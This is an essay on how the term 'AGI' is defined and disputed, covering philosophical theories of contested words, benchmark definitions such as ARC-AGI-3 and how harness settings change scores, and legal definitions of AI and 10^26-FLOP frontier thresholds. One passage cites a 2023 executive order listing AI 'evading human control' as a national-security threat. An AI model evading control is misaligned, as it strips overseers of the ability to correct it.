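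He makes a further exception for words with strong associations, such as "torture" and "terrorism". Even if a philosopher distinguishes two senses of "torture", the public will judge an official very differently depending on whether people apply the word to what the official did. "AGI" has some of this power. Investors and governments have planned for the arrival of something by that name, and they may act differently if they come to believe it has arrived.

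Two other philosophers, Tim Sundell and David Plunkett, have built a theory around arguments of this kind. In *Metalinguistic Negotiation*, they describe speakers who negotiate how to use a word, for example which concept it should express or where to draw the line if it is vague, without asserting things that conflict. They call this a metalinguistic negotiation. People can do it openly, by saying "We should use the word this way." But Plunkett, Sterken and Sundell explain in *Generics and Metalinguistic Negotiation* that people usually do it implicitly, by using the word in competing ways and appearing to argue about the facts.

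Pluto shows how this view differs from Chalmers's. If the word "planet" is banned, people may still disagree about whether astronomers should define their terms in whatever way is most useful to science or should respect tradition. Chalmers doesn't count this as part of the dispute about Pluto, because it bears on Pluto only through the word "planet". For Sundell and Plunkett, it could be what people are arguing about, and a genuine disagreement. Both sides can accept this description of the case, but they differ over how often such arguments are worth having. That surely depends on the word, and people are affected very little if Pluto stops being a planet.

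On this view, Huang may have been proposing that we use "AGI" for systems like Astra, and Walsh may have been proposing that we save it for a machine with the full range of human abilities. One sign of a negotiation is that people keep arguing after someone has pointed out the ambiguity. James's group had no reason to continue. But if somebody told Walsh and Huang that they meant different things by "AGI", both might well reply that their own meaning was the right one.

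Marques criticizes Sundell and Plunkett's theory in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, arguing that negotiating over a word is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. Some cases seem to support her. Two cooks might negotiate over how much salt is in a "pinch" without disagreeing about anything they value, and two people who use "AGI" the same way might disagree about whether companies should build it. If Marques is right, even complete agreement about the word would not resolve the disagreement about values.

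Implicit negotiation can also mislead readers, who will probably take the headline "AGI has arrived" as news about a machine and not as a proposal about vocabulary. It would be better to make the proposal openly, and the method of elimination is useful here after all. One can ask the policy question "Should governments now do what they planned to do when AGI arrived?" without the word "AGI" by listing the plans and asking whether Astra's abilities justify each of them. Chalmers recommends something similar when an argument turns out to rest on a disagreement about what matters, which is that the parties argue about that disagreement directly.

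### Is "AGI" an empty word, or a self-interested one?

Some critics would rather drop the term AGI. In *The Myth of AGI*, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender (2025) call it a vague signifier for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance. They say that definitions of AGI mostly suit the finances of the companies trying to build it, or the beliefs of a fringe movement, and that talk of AGI helps executives avoid accountability. They also think that promises of AGI helped motivate both the Stargate data-centre project and the ten-year ban on state AI regulation that the US House of Representatives had passed in a funding bill. Siegler and Altman both call AGI a marketing term, and Altman added that it was an irrelevant one.

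These critics make two different charges, that "AGI" has no meaning and that it has too many. The second seems more accurate. If the word were empty, Huang's announcement couldn't have been false, and nobody could have contradicted it. But people did contradict it, by saying what they took the word to mean. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, one of the best-known sceptics about claims of AGI, doesn't think the word is empty. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, he complains that such claims confuse high benchmark scores with real-world flexibility, which he says has historically been central to the idea. Walsh and Halperin also had something fairly definite in mind.

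The charge of self-interest is stronger. Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI, and he obviously does. Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI, and Huang mentioned in his announcement that Astra had trained on 100,000 of Nvidia's chips. His incentive is a reason to check what he says, especially since he had declared AGI twice before, by Fortune's count, but it isn't a reason to think he is wrong, because it has no effect on how many chores Astra can finish without help. People who have spent years predicting that AI would disappoint also have something to lose.

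Part of Hanna and Bender's case is out of date. In June 2025 they described chatbots as proficient at one thing, predicting words from other words. Fifteen months later, that was a poor description of OpenAI's Astra, whatever one calls such a system. OpenAI showed Astra laying out a circuit board, drafting a tax return and building a 3D game, and Astra had helped improve a mathematical result about the gaps between prime numbers.

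Their political complaint doesn't depend on that description, though, and banning the word makes it sharper. They quote Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as saying in effect that we needn't worry about AI's emissions because AGI will solve climate change. Without "AGI", the claim is that some future computer program will solve climate change, and listeners would naturally ask which program, how and by when. A politician who had to answer those questions would find it harder to use AGI as an excuse. Hanna and Bender suggest asking which social or political problems the speaker wants to paper over, but that question is about motives, so the speaker can easily change the subject.

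### Is "AGI" permanently contested?

The philosopher W. B. Gallie thought that the use of some concepts involves "endless disputes about their proper uses" (quoted in the encyclopedia article *Essentially contested concept*), and that this needn't be anyone's fault. *Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) starts from an ordinary disagreement about whether a picture is painted in oils or tempera. The two sides agree on what it would take for either to be right. People who disagree about concepts such as art and social justice don't have that kind of agreement. Even the central examples of these concepts are open to challenge, not just the borderline cases.

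Gallie gave seven conditions for such a concept, and "AGI" easily meets several of them. The concept must be complex, and people must be able to describe it differently by weighting its parts differently. OpenAI's charter gives most weight to economic value, Stratechery's interviewer to learning, and Walsh to completeness. The concept must also be open to change in new circumstances. For decades, many people would have accepted a machine that could talk like a human as enough, but the interviewer said AI had passed that point long ago and he wanted something else. The parties must also know that others contest their use of the word, and Brockman acknowledged that people have their own definitions of AGI.

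Gallie also required the concept to express a value judgement, usually by crediting somebody with an achievement. "AGI" does this when a company uses it to describe its own product. But many people fear AGI, and a person could sincerely say, without meaning any praise, that a company had built it. In this respect "AGI" is closer to "atomic bomb" than to "art", because many people wish the achievement that "atomic bomb" names had never happened.

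"AGI" does worst on the sixth condition. Gallie thought that rival users must all look back to an original example whose authority they accept, and there is no agreed example of AGI. The nearest thing is a human being, and the "well-educated adult" in Halperin's standard is an attempt to use one. But this settles little. Johnson asks of the phrase "smarter than humans" which humans are meant, at what, under what conditions and with which tools. A well-educated adult can't read a thousand contracts in an afternoon but can learn to drive in a few weeks, and people disagree about which of these facts matters.

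Gallie's seventh condition is that competition between rival uses must maintain or improve the quality of what the original example stood for. This benefit is also his best reason for letting the argument continue. For AGI, the record is mixed. Johnson's objections are useful to anyone designing a test, and critics who say that existing tests miss flexibility give researchers a reason to build new ones. But a company can also compete without improving anything, by choosing whichever definition its latest model meets.

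Another reason to doubt that "AGI" belongs on Gallie's list is that the argument over it could end, whereas no painting will ever stop people arguing about what art is. If a machine could do everything that any person can do, including physical tasks such as making coffee, it would meet every definition based on ability, and hardly anybody would deny that it was AGI.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving offered a simpler explanation in 2026. He compared AGI to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. Someone setting out from the other side of the country can say "I'm driving to the Bay Area" and everyone will understand. The vagueness starts to matter only when the driver gets close and it's unclear which town counts as arriving. This fits what Brockman told Stratechery, that people at OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but it hadn't happened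 that way. If Irving is right, the arguments of September 2026 are a sign that AI is near the border of what counts as AGI, and they might fade once it is well past that border.

The comparison probably makes the matter look too easy. A driver is in one place at a time, while an AI system can be far ahead of people at mathematics and behind them at housework. Drivers also agree on where San Francisco is, whereas Joscha Bach, who expects true intelligence to need far less training text, may believe that the AI companies are on the wrong road altogether. His disagreement with Agüera y Arcas looks more like the kind of dispute Gallie described. Still, Irving seems right about many of the people who argue over AGI. They have roughly the same destination in mind, so when a law or forecast needs a fixed threshold, they can simply choose one.

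A legislator who defines a word picks one of its possible meanings, and the choice can cut off an argument worth having. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by "economically valuable work". Johnson objects that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward, and that the definition favours productivity over care, ethical judgement and democratic reasoning. She is arguing about what the word should mean, and she makes a real point about values, whether or not one agrees with it. If a legislature copied the charter's wording into a statute on AGI, officials applying it would ask only about economically valuable work, and Johnson's objection would have no bearing on their decisions.

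Johnson could still make her argument elsewhere, because a definition in one statute doesn't control how anyone else speaks. Lawmakers who discuss the wording in a public hearing also give people like her a chance to object before it binds anyone. They are less likely to get that chance when drafters copy a definition, as Garcia and Tursman found they often do. The legislature would then have sided with OpenAI without knowing that the definition was disputed.

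## What does an operational definition of AGI measure, and what does it leave out?

An operational definition of AGI sets out in advance which tasks a system is tested on, which people it is compared with, and what score it needs to pass. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. If a legislature copied that into a statute, someone would still have to make those choices before officials could apply it. Researchers have written several operational definitions of AGI, and the same model can do well on one and badly on another.

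### Does the test give the word its meaning?

The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927) that a concept means nothing more than the operations people use to measure it. Philosophers call this view operationalism. It implies that anyone who knows how to measure length knows everything "length" means.

Bridgman accepted the odd consequence that different measuring operations, strictly speaking, define different concepts. A surveyor measures a room with a tape but the distance to a hill with a telescope and trigonometry, so we ought to have two words for length. The standard objection is that every new test would then define a new concept. If "temperature" meant the reading on one kind of thermometer, nobody could build a more accurate thermometer or say that the old one had been wrong, because the new instrument would be measuring something else.

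Bridgman held that people can safely use one word for two measurement procedures as long as the procedures agree wherever both work. This works for length, but it doesn't help much with AGI, because the tests often disagree. A strict operationalist who defined AGI as passing some test would have to say that every system that passes is AGI, and that a critic who thought the test missed something important was talking about another concept.

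Carnap's explication is milder, because people can judge the new, more exact concept to be a bad replacement for the old one. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) applies Carnap's four requirements to AGI: similarity to the old concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. Carnap thought simplicity mattered least. His example was "fish", which people once used for roughly any animal that lives in water. Zoologists replaced that concept with a narrower one that leaves out whales. The new concept differs from the old one, but it is more fruitful because zoologists can say many more things that are true of all the animals it covers.

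It is hard to meet all four requirements at once. "A machine as clever as a person" is close to what many people mean by AGI, but it is very inexact. "A machine that scores above 90% on ARC-AGI-3" is exact and simple, but few people mean that by AGI. Fruitfulness also depends on what the definition is for. Aguilera Briones points out that false alarms are tolerable for somebody who wants early warning of a risk, but not for somebody who has to rule on whether AGI has arrived.

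### Counting jobs and grading levels

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by whether a system can do most work. This measures something people care about, since AGI matters to most of them because of what it could do to their jobs. But the charter doesn't specify how good the work must be, how much supervision is allowed or what it may cost. It also doesn't define "most", so a system might be able to do most work as measured by number of workers but not by wages.

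Economic value is also an unreliable guide to intelligence. A company may replace a worker with a machine that does the job worse but much more cheaply. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) gives the example of the iPhone, which has generated billions of dollars without being generally intelligent.

The closest current results for the charter's definition are scores on computer and office tasks. According to the AGI Society, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. None of these scores measures a share of the economy. The choice of tasks can also determine whether a new model counts as progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis found Astra better than its predecessor at long knowledge-work tasks but worse, by about the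 same amount, on a benchmark that weights tasks by economic importance.

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023) grades systems separately by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do, instead of setting a single threshold for AGI. Performance runs from "emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person) through "competent" (at least as good as the median skilled adult), "expert" and "virtuoso" to "superhuman". A chess program can therefore be superhuman at a narrow task, while the general-purpose chatbots of 2023 were only emerging. Most earlier ideas of AGI correspond to "Competent AGI", one level above those chatbots.

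This is a sensible way to describe machines with uneven abilities, and it makes it harder for a company to announce AGI on the strength of one good result. But the DeepMind researchers described what a suitable set of tests would look like without supplying one, and we can't use their placement of the 2023 chatbots to place Astra. Someone would first have to choose the tasks, and the charter has the same problem.

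### Ten abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. Basil Halperin used this standard when he denied that Astra was AGI. Their paper has 33 authors, including the sceptic Gary Marcus and Google's former head Eric Schmidt, so people with quite different expectations of AI agreed on a definition.

They turned the phrase into a test using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together. They chose ten broad abilities and gave each 10 points out of 100. Some of the tasks are very simple, such as saying what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete, or drawing as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds.

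| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

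GPT-5's original total, published in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64*, was 58, and some later work still uses that number. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues listed only these two models on their page, although GPT-5 was by then a year old and several generations behind. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* names visual processing and continual learning as the hardest gaps remaining after GPT-5.

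The zeros for memory storage are relevant to the argument between Greg Brockman and his interviewer about whether written notes are enough. Hendrycks and colleagues say a long working memory covers up the lack of real long-term storage, is inefficient, and fails when a job needs days or weeks of accumulated experience. Somebody grading Astra would have to decide whether a model that looks things up in its own notes has remembered them. The definition leaves that question open but limits its effect on the score to 10 points out of 100.

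The definition deliberately leaves out bodily abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that the underlying theory includes six abilities that the definition omits, most of them physical or sensory, such as touch and smell. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure the mind, not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". By contrast, *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a generality score that takes half its value from sensory and motor ability, so a machine with perfect cognitive marks and no body would get only half marks.

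Psychologists developed these tests for people. Someone who can repeat a long string of digits usually has a good working memory for other things too, so a psychologist can learn a lot from a short test. Nobody has shown that the same inference holds for a language model. As Aguilera Briones puts it, a century of testing humans makes the procedure reproducible but doesn't establish that a score means the same thing for a machine.

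### How the average decides the verdict

Suppose a machine scores 100 on nine abilities and 0 on the tenth, long-term memory storage. The arithmetic mean, the sum of the ten scores divided by ten, is 90. The geometric mean, the tenth root of their product, is 0 because one score is 0. If a contract defined AGI as an average score of at least 90, the choice of mean would decide whether this machine was AGI, even though everyone agreed on all ten scores.

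Fourati (2025) argues in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that the arithmetic mean is too generous. A person with no long-term memory could not make up for it by being very good at mathematics, and Fourati thinks general intelligence requires at least a decent level of every essential ability. GPT-5 scores 58 on the arithmetic mean, 16 on the geometric mean, and 0 on the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even further.

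GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, so its geometric mean should be 0, not 16. Fourati's formula gives 16 because it replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, and the result depends heavily on how tiny that number is. If the formula used one point out of 100 instead, GPT-5 would score about 39. In the invented example, raising the machine's worst score from 0 to 1 would raise its geometric mean from 0 to 63, but its arithmetic mean only from 90 to 90.1. So the geometric mean is also flawed, because it can change greatly with differences that no tester could measure reliably.

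Fourati's preferred score averages the results over a range of means, from lenient to harsh, and gives GPT-5 a 24 and GPT-4 a 7. One argument for it is that GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a hard reasoning benchmark, which is closer to 24 than to 58. This is weak support, because ARC-AGI-2 tests only one kind of ability and someone could have found an easier benchmark that agreed with 58.

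Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that their total can hide a serious weakness. An AI with a score of 90 and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total. Their definition partly avoids the problem because they reserve "AGI" for a score of 100, which a machine can reach on either mean only by getting full marks in everything. The choice of mean matters when somebody sets a lower pass mark, or takes 57% to mean that GPT-5 was 57% of the way to AGI.

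### Learning an unfamiliar game

François Chollet, the AI researcher who designed the ARC-AGI benchmarks, has since 2019 defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He thinks it is a mistake to count what a system can already do, because a system can do well at almost any task if its developers supply enough training data. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) accordingly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

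The unfamiliar environments in this benchmark are small puzzle games on a coloured grid. The player must work out the rules and the goal, then win in as few actions as possible. The AI's score on each level is the number of actions a human player took divided by the number the AI took, squared. If the human needed 10 actions and the AI needed 20, the AI scores 25%. Later levels count for more.

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. The latest scores in ARC Prize's *Results*, from November, are 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The test's designers had predicted that AI systems might solve the games but would need many more actions than people. But GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

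These percentages depend on several scoring choices that aren't visible in the results, including the human standard. The designers kept only games that at least two out of ten testers could finish, and set the standard for each level by a middling performer among those who completed it. An ordinary person who gets stuck on some levels and plays inefficiently on others would therefore score far below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

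Another choice is to count only actions, with no limit on how long a model can think between moves. ARC Prize spent $18,817 on Astra's best run, or about $340 a game if the test set still has 55 games, as it did in the spring. It paid its human testers less than $20 a game. Astra therefore learns more efficiently than people when efficiency is measured in moves, but not when it is measured in money. The designers admit that measuring efficiency by actions alone was an "opinionated decision". That measure is reasonable for comparing how quickly two players understand a game, but the phrase "as efficiently as a human can" doesn't imply it.

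### One model, two scores

Astra got two different scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%, because it was run with two different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that passes it the state of the game and determines what it can remember. ARC Prize's standard harness lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to write. The provider adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning and condenses long histories so that the model can keep using earlier work.

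The setup affected Astra's score more than its reasoning effort did. TNW points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none". That is 34 points higher than its score with maximum effort in the standard harness.

ARC Prize originally planned to keep harnesses off its official leaderboard. It had good reason to want a plain setup, because engineers can build their own understanding of the games into a harness. In an early trial, researchers built harnesses around three of the public games and then tried them on others. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another, which suggests that the improvement largely reflected the engineers' understanding of the first game.

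Even a plain setup can affect the score. In July OpenAI investigated its GPT-5.6 Sol model's poor score on ARC-AGI-3 and found that the official software discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew long, so the model had to work out the game afresh at each turn. With both settings changed, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize replied that a standard approach without special settings for each company kept the comparison fair, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports.

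The standard score is better suited to comparing two companies' models under equal conditions. There is a better case for using the adapter to compare Astra with a person, because human players remember what they were just thinking and don't have to rely on notes. The adapter uses general features that any OpenAI customer can switch on, and it contains no hints about the games. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. Perhaps it should, but a person with severe amnesia might also fail under those conditions, and we wouldn't conclude that the person lacked general intelligence.

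Bridgman would have said that the two setups define two concepts. Majumdar (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically in *The Relativity of AGI*. Majumdar argues that a claim that a system is AGI is "not false but undefined" until the speaker has specified the tasks, how often each kind comes up, how to measure success, and what resources, including memory, the system may use. The statement "Astra scores 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3" is incomplete because it omits the memory allowance, and changing that allowance moved the score by 37 points.

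Majumdar also proves that no computer program can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is AGI. This has limited practical importance, since a similar result holds for almost any interesting question about what programs do, and engineers still test particular programs. The point about how often each kind of task comes up is more useful in practice, because a system that only just meets a 95% pass mark will fail if the examiners include slightly more of the tasks it is bad at.

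Almost immediately, many reports misled people by leaving out the setup and comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the official software. TNW made the same comparison and later corrected it. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement in two months.

In this case, though, an exact test helped people argue productively. OpenAI could identify two settings, change them and publish the difference. ARC Prize then ran Astra both ways, released the full table and decided to report both kinds of score from then on. Nobody could have done this with the claim that "the AGI era" had begun. The reporting is still incomplete, because ARC Prize's list of November results doesn't show which setup produced each score, and the *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* says only that it could be either.

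### One claim under several definitions

In a June 2026 study, Aguilera Briones set out to show how much a judgment about whether AGI has been achieved depends on the definition used. He sorts published definitions into five families by what they measure: task performance, substitution for human labor, position on a scale of levels, a profile of abilities, or learning efficiency. A sixth position rejects any single threshold.

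It then rates a leading example of each family as high, partial or low on five criteria: whether evaluators could apply the definition as a test, whether it requires breadth, whether it is explicit about autonomy, whether it specifies whom to compare the system with, and whether its meaning stays stable over time. It gives no overall score. A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who stands to gain from the verdict, who certifies it and who can change it. The ability-profile and learning-efficiency definitions did best on the five criteria, and plain task performance did worst.

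The main demonstration applies these families of definitions to the strong claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only the task-performance family could confirm this claim, and only if one accepts the chosen tasks as broad enough. The economic family cannot settle it without evidence that AI is replacing workers across the economy. DeepMind's levels classify the systems as "emerging", and the other two measuring families do not confirm the claim either.

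Hendrycks and colleagues require a system to match a "well-educated adult" in all ten abilities. A speaker making the claim uses the same phrase but applies it to whichever tasks they choose, so a listener may well think that the system has passed the harder test.

Much of the result follows from the wording. Being better at many tasks isn't enough to meet a definition that requires all ten abilities. Aguilera Briones also chose the definitions, devised the criteria, did all the scoring and wrote the claim, which reconstructs a common argument rather than quoting anyone. Nobody else has yet applied the method to see whether they get the same ratings. Aguilera Briones acknowledges all this, as well as a professional interest in the paper's conclusion that countries should be able to contest definitions written elsewhere.

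The evidence is also old, dating from 2024 and 2025. For learning efficiency, it is mainly a 24% score on ARC-AGI-2. That score came from a competition with tight limits on computing power, which a small model won, so it was a poor guide to what the best commercial systems could do. GPT-6.2 now scores 95.8% on the same benchmark.

If the exercise were repeated with Astra, the learning-efficiency family would be the hardest to judge. The ARC Prize Foundation wrote in advance that a system would beat ARC-AGI-3 by matching human efficiency on games it had never seen, and Astra has done that. If the benchmark were the definition, as Bridgman's view would suggest, Astra would be AGI. ARC Prize denies that the result shows this, because the games have fixed rules and clear endings and the real world often has neither. It had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did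 not change its standard after seeing the result. It regards the benchmark as evidence about an ability to learn any human skill, and it is now working on a harder one.

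## How do laws define AI and frontier models, and do the definitions hold?

A state official who enforces California's SB 53 must treat every model that meets the act's definition as a frontier model, even if the definition now seems poor. The ARC Prize Foundation, by contrast, could decide for itself what Astra's score proved.

Legislators limit officials' discretion in this way partly to give companies notice. A developer should be able to find out which duties an expensive training run will trigger before starting it. Fixed terms also limit an office's jurisdiction, so that an office that collects reports about frontier models can't start demanding them about spreadsheet software. And two companies in the same position should get the same answer, whichever official they deal with. A law that covered "any model the Attorney General finds worrying" would never go out of date, but companies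 couldn't plan for it and would suspect favouritism whenever the Attorney General used it.

### Why definitions meet cases nobody foresaw

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule clearly covers a family car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle or a toy car with an electric motor. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart argued that careful drafting can reduce such doubts but never end them. Legislators can't foresee every combination of facts, so they haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. Whoever applies the rule to the toy car has to weigh quiet in the park against the children's fun for the first time.

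Hart took his term for this, "open texture", from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who had written about words in general in 1945. Waismann asked what we would say about a creature that seemed to be an ordinary cat and then grew to a gigantic size. Our rules for using "cat" don't cover this case, because nobody thought they needed to. Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. People could make "heap" precise by agreeing on a number of grains, but the word would still have open texture, because no set of rules covers every situation that could arise.

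A threshold like 10^26 operations therefore removes nearly all the vagueness from "frontier model" but leaves its open texture. Someone may still invent a way of building models that changes what the count means. US judges will increasingly have to settle such cases, because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

### "Artificial intelligence" in statutes

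Congress first defined AI in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2019. The definition has five overlapping formulations, according to *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), the Aspen Digital handbook that Garcia and Tursman helped to edit. One covers any system that performs tasks in unpredictable circumstances "without significant human oversight". Another covers systems designed to think or act like a human, and a third any set of techniques "designed to approximate a cognitive task".

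The Department of Defense had good reasons to want a broad definition. It was setting up an office to coordinate AI work, tracking spending and justifying budgets, and it didn't want to leave out a technique that might matter later. A broad definition causes more problems in a law that regulates companies. This one covers techniques that approximate a cognitive task, which, as Adams and colleagues point out, could include basic statistical models. Yet drafters have adopted it by reference more often than any other definition.

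The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft from June, still repeats four of the five formulations almost word for word. Seven weeks later, the same congressman, Jay Obernolte, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which refers instead to the definition of AI in a 2020 statute. The inconsistency looks careless but probably does little harm, because the main duties in both bills fall on developers of frontier models, which are clearly AI.

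The 2020 definition took its wording from one that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted in May 2019. It describes an AI system as a machine-based system that can, for "human-defined objectives", make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" that influence its surroundings. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, lawyers had to ask whether a poem was a prediction, a recommendation or a decision. It is arguably a prediction, since a language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment, but the people who wrote the definition hadn't had to consider the question.

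The OECD revised its wording in November 2023, adding "content" to the list of outputs and allowing objectives to be explicit or implicit, since nobody specifies all of a language model's objectives. Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act follows the revision closely. It covers a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". California's definition of an AI model, which Counsel Stack reproduces, uses much the same words. Congress hasn't updated the 2020 statute, so the FRONTIER Act referred to a definition written before ChatGPT.

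Most of the European definition could describe ordinary software, so the word "infers" largely determines what it covers. In February 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on the definition, which don't bind the courts. They exclude basic data processing, forecasts that just take an average, and a chess program that searches through possible moves and rates positions by rules people wrote. By that reasoning Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, might not count as AI, although it appears in most histories of the field. This would be a strange account of what AI is, but it is sensible for deciding what to regulate, because chess programs don't need regulating.

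Weitzel's *Defining Artificial Intelligence* collects one hundred definitions from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. A quarter of the jurisdictions used definitions broad enough to cover a dollar-store calculator or a sundial, which takes in sunlight and produces an output that people act on. Another third had no definition. Officials are unlikely to prosecute a sundial maker, so common sense narrows these definitions in practice. But a company that has to rely on an official's common sense gets less notice of whether the law covers it than the definition was supposed to give.

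Some legislators have avoided the problem by defining systems by what they do to people. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2019 federal bill, covered "automated decision systems" of any kind, and Adams and colleagues report that such definitions needed no update when ChatGPT arrived. This approach works well for a law about loans or hiring. It is less useful to a legislator worried about theft of a model's parameters, which could happen before anyone uses the model to make a decision.

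### Counting operations before a model exists

Legislators who wanted to single out the most powerful models chose to count the arithmetic operations used in training, partly because developers can estimate the total in advance. The usual formula is C = 6ND, where C is the number of operations (FLOP), N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training text.

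The 6 is the approximate number of operations the computer performs per parameter for each token. To make a prediction, it multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. It then works backwards through the model to calculate how changing each parameter would have affected the error, which takes about four more.

Suppose a company trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens:

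6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13) = 9.9 × 10^25

This is about 10^26 FLOP, but California's definition requires more than 10^26, so by this estimate the model falls just short. Training it on another trillion tokens would put it over the threshold. A model a fifth of the size would use the same amount of compute if it were trained on five times as much text.

The formula leaves out some smaller calculations, so a company this close to the threshold would need a full count. It also needs adjusting for models that use only some of their parameters on each token, as many now do. If the model in the example had 500 billion parameters but used only 50 billion on each token, training it on the same text would take about 10^25 FLOP. A model's advertised size is therefore a poor guide to which side of a threshold it is on.

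| Law or guidance | Threshold in FLOP | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, July 2025 | 10^23 | Suggests that a model is "general-purpose", if it also generates language, or makes images or video from text |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Creates a presumption of "systemic risk", which the developer can rebut |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Makes a general-purpose model a "frontier model" |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Same as California |
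| Illinois's SB 315 | 10^26 | Same as California |

The lowest of these thresholds leaves the most room for judgment. According to the Commission's guidelines, 10^23 FLOP is typical for a model with one billion parameters and a lot of training data (about 17 trillion tokens, by the formula). But a model above the line can still fall outside the general-purpose category if it only does a narrow task, such as transcribing speech or generating music, and a model below it can fall inside if it is unusually general. The Commission has in effect planned for open texture, which gives developers less certainty. The act's definition also requires a general-purpose model to perform many tasks competently, but developers get no explanation of what "competently" means.

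### How 10^26 spread

*Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) traces the policy use of "frontier" to July 2023, when two different definitions appeared within three weeks. A paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier models as highly capable models whose abilities could pose severe risks to public safety. Then Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, which defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least a year.

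A model can fit one of those meanings without fitting the other. A model that can help somebody make a biological weapon keeps that ability after better models overtake it, but it will eventually drop out of the Forum's definition. Much of the later argument about thresholds comes from people using one word for both ideas. Senator Adam Schiff's office did so in a December 2026 release about oversight of "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development", carried by Targeted News Service.

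President Biden's executive order of October 2023 defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that had tens of billions of parameters and performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that threatened national security, such as designing weapons or evading human control. The order required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. These thresholds were to apply until the Department of Commerce set its own. The department's proposed rules kept the 10^26 threshold, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

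Lawmakers continued to use the order's threshold of 10^26 operations. California's legislature passed SB 53 later that year with the order's phrase "integer or floating-point operations" intact. New York's original text differed by requiring a model to have cost at least $100 million in computing and by also covering models distilled from larger ones. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's language, and Illinois adopted a matching definition. A 2025 bill in Congress, which Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes, also used 10^26, as did the Great American AI Act draft and the July text of the FRONTIER Act.

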